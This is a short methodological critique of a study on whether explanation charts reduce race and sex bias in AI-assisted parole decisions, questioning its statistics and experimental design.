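The paper concludes that the explanations significantly reduced both race and sex bias. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as without help, and an absolute gap shrinks as the number of decisions grows. With eight decisions, each group's accuracy rests on four candidates, so even an unbiased person will usually show a large gap. In all three conditions, the measured gaps are no larger than chance would produce. The paper reports that the unequal numbers did not matter in a simulation run beforehand,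 which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The paper also reports that participants became better at identifying future offenders. Among the candidates they denied parole, the share who reoffended rose from 45 per cent without help to 63 per cent with the chart. The 45 per cent figure is odd because half of the candidates were reoffenders, so anyone who is right more than half of the time overall must also be right in more than half of their denials. The average may be this low, despite an overall accuracy of 60 per cent, because some participants denied parole only once or twice in eight decisions.

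The chart made the tool significantly harder to use, and participants correctly identified the direction of the bias only 60 per cent of the time. They followed the AI's advice about as often with the chart as without it. A fairer test would give participants the same number of decisions in every condition and show them attributions from a real model.
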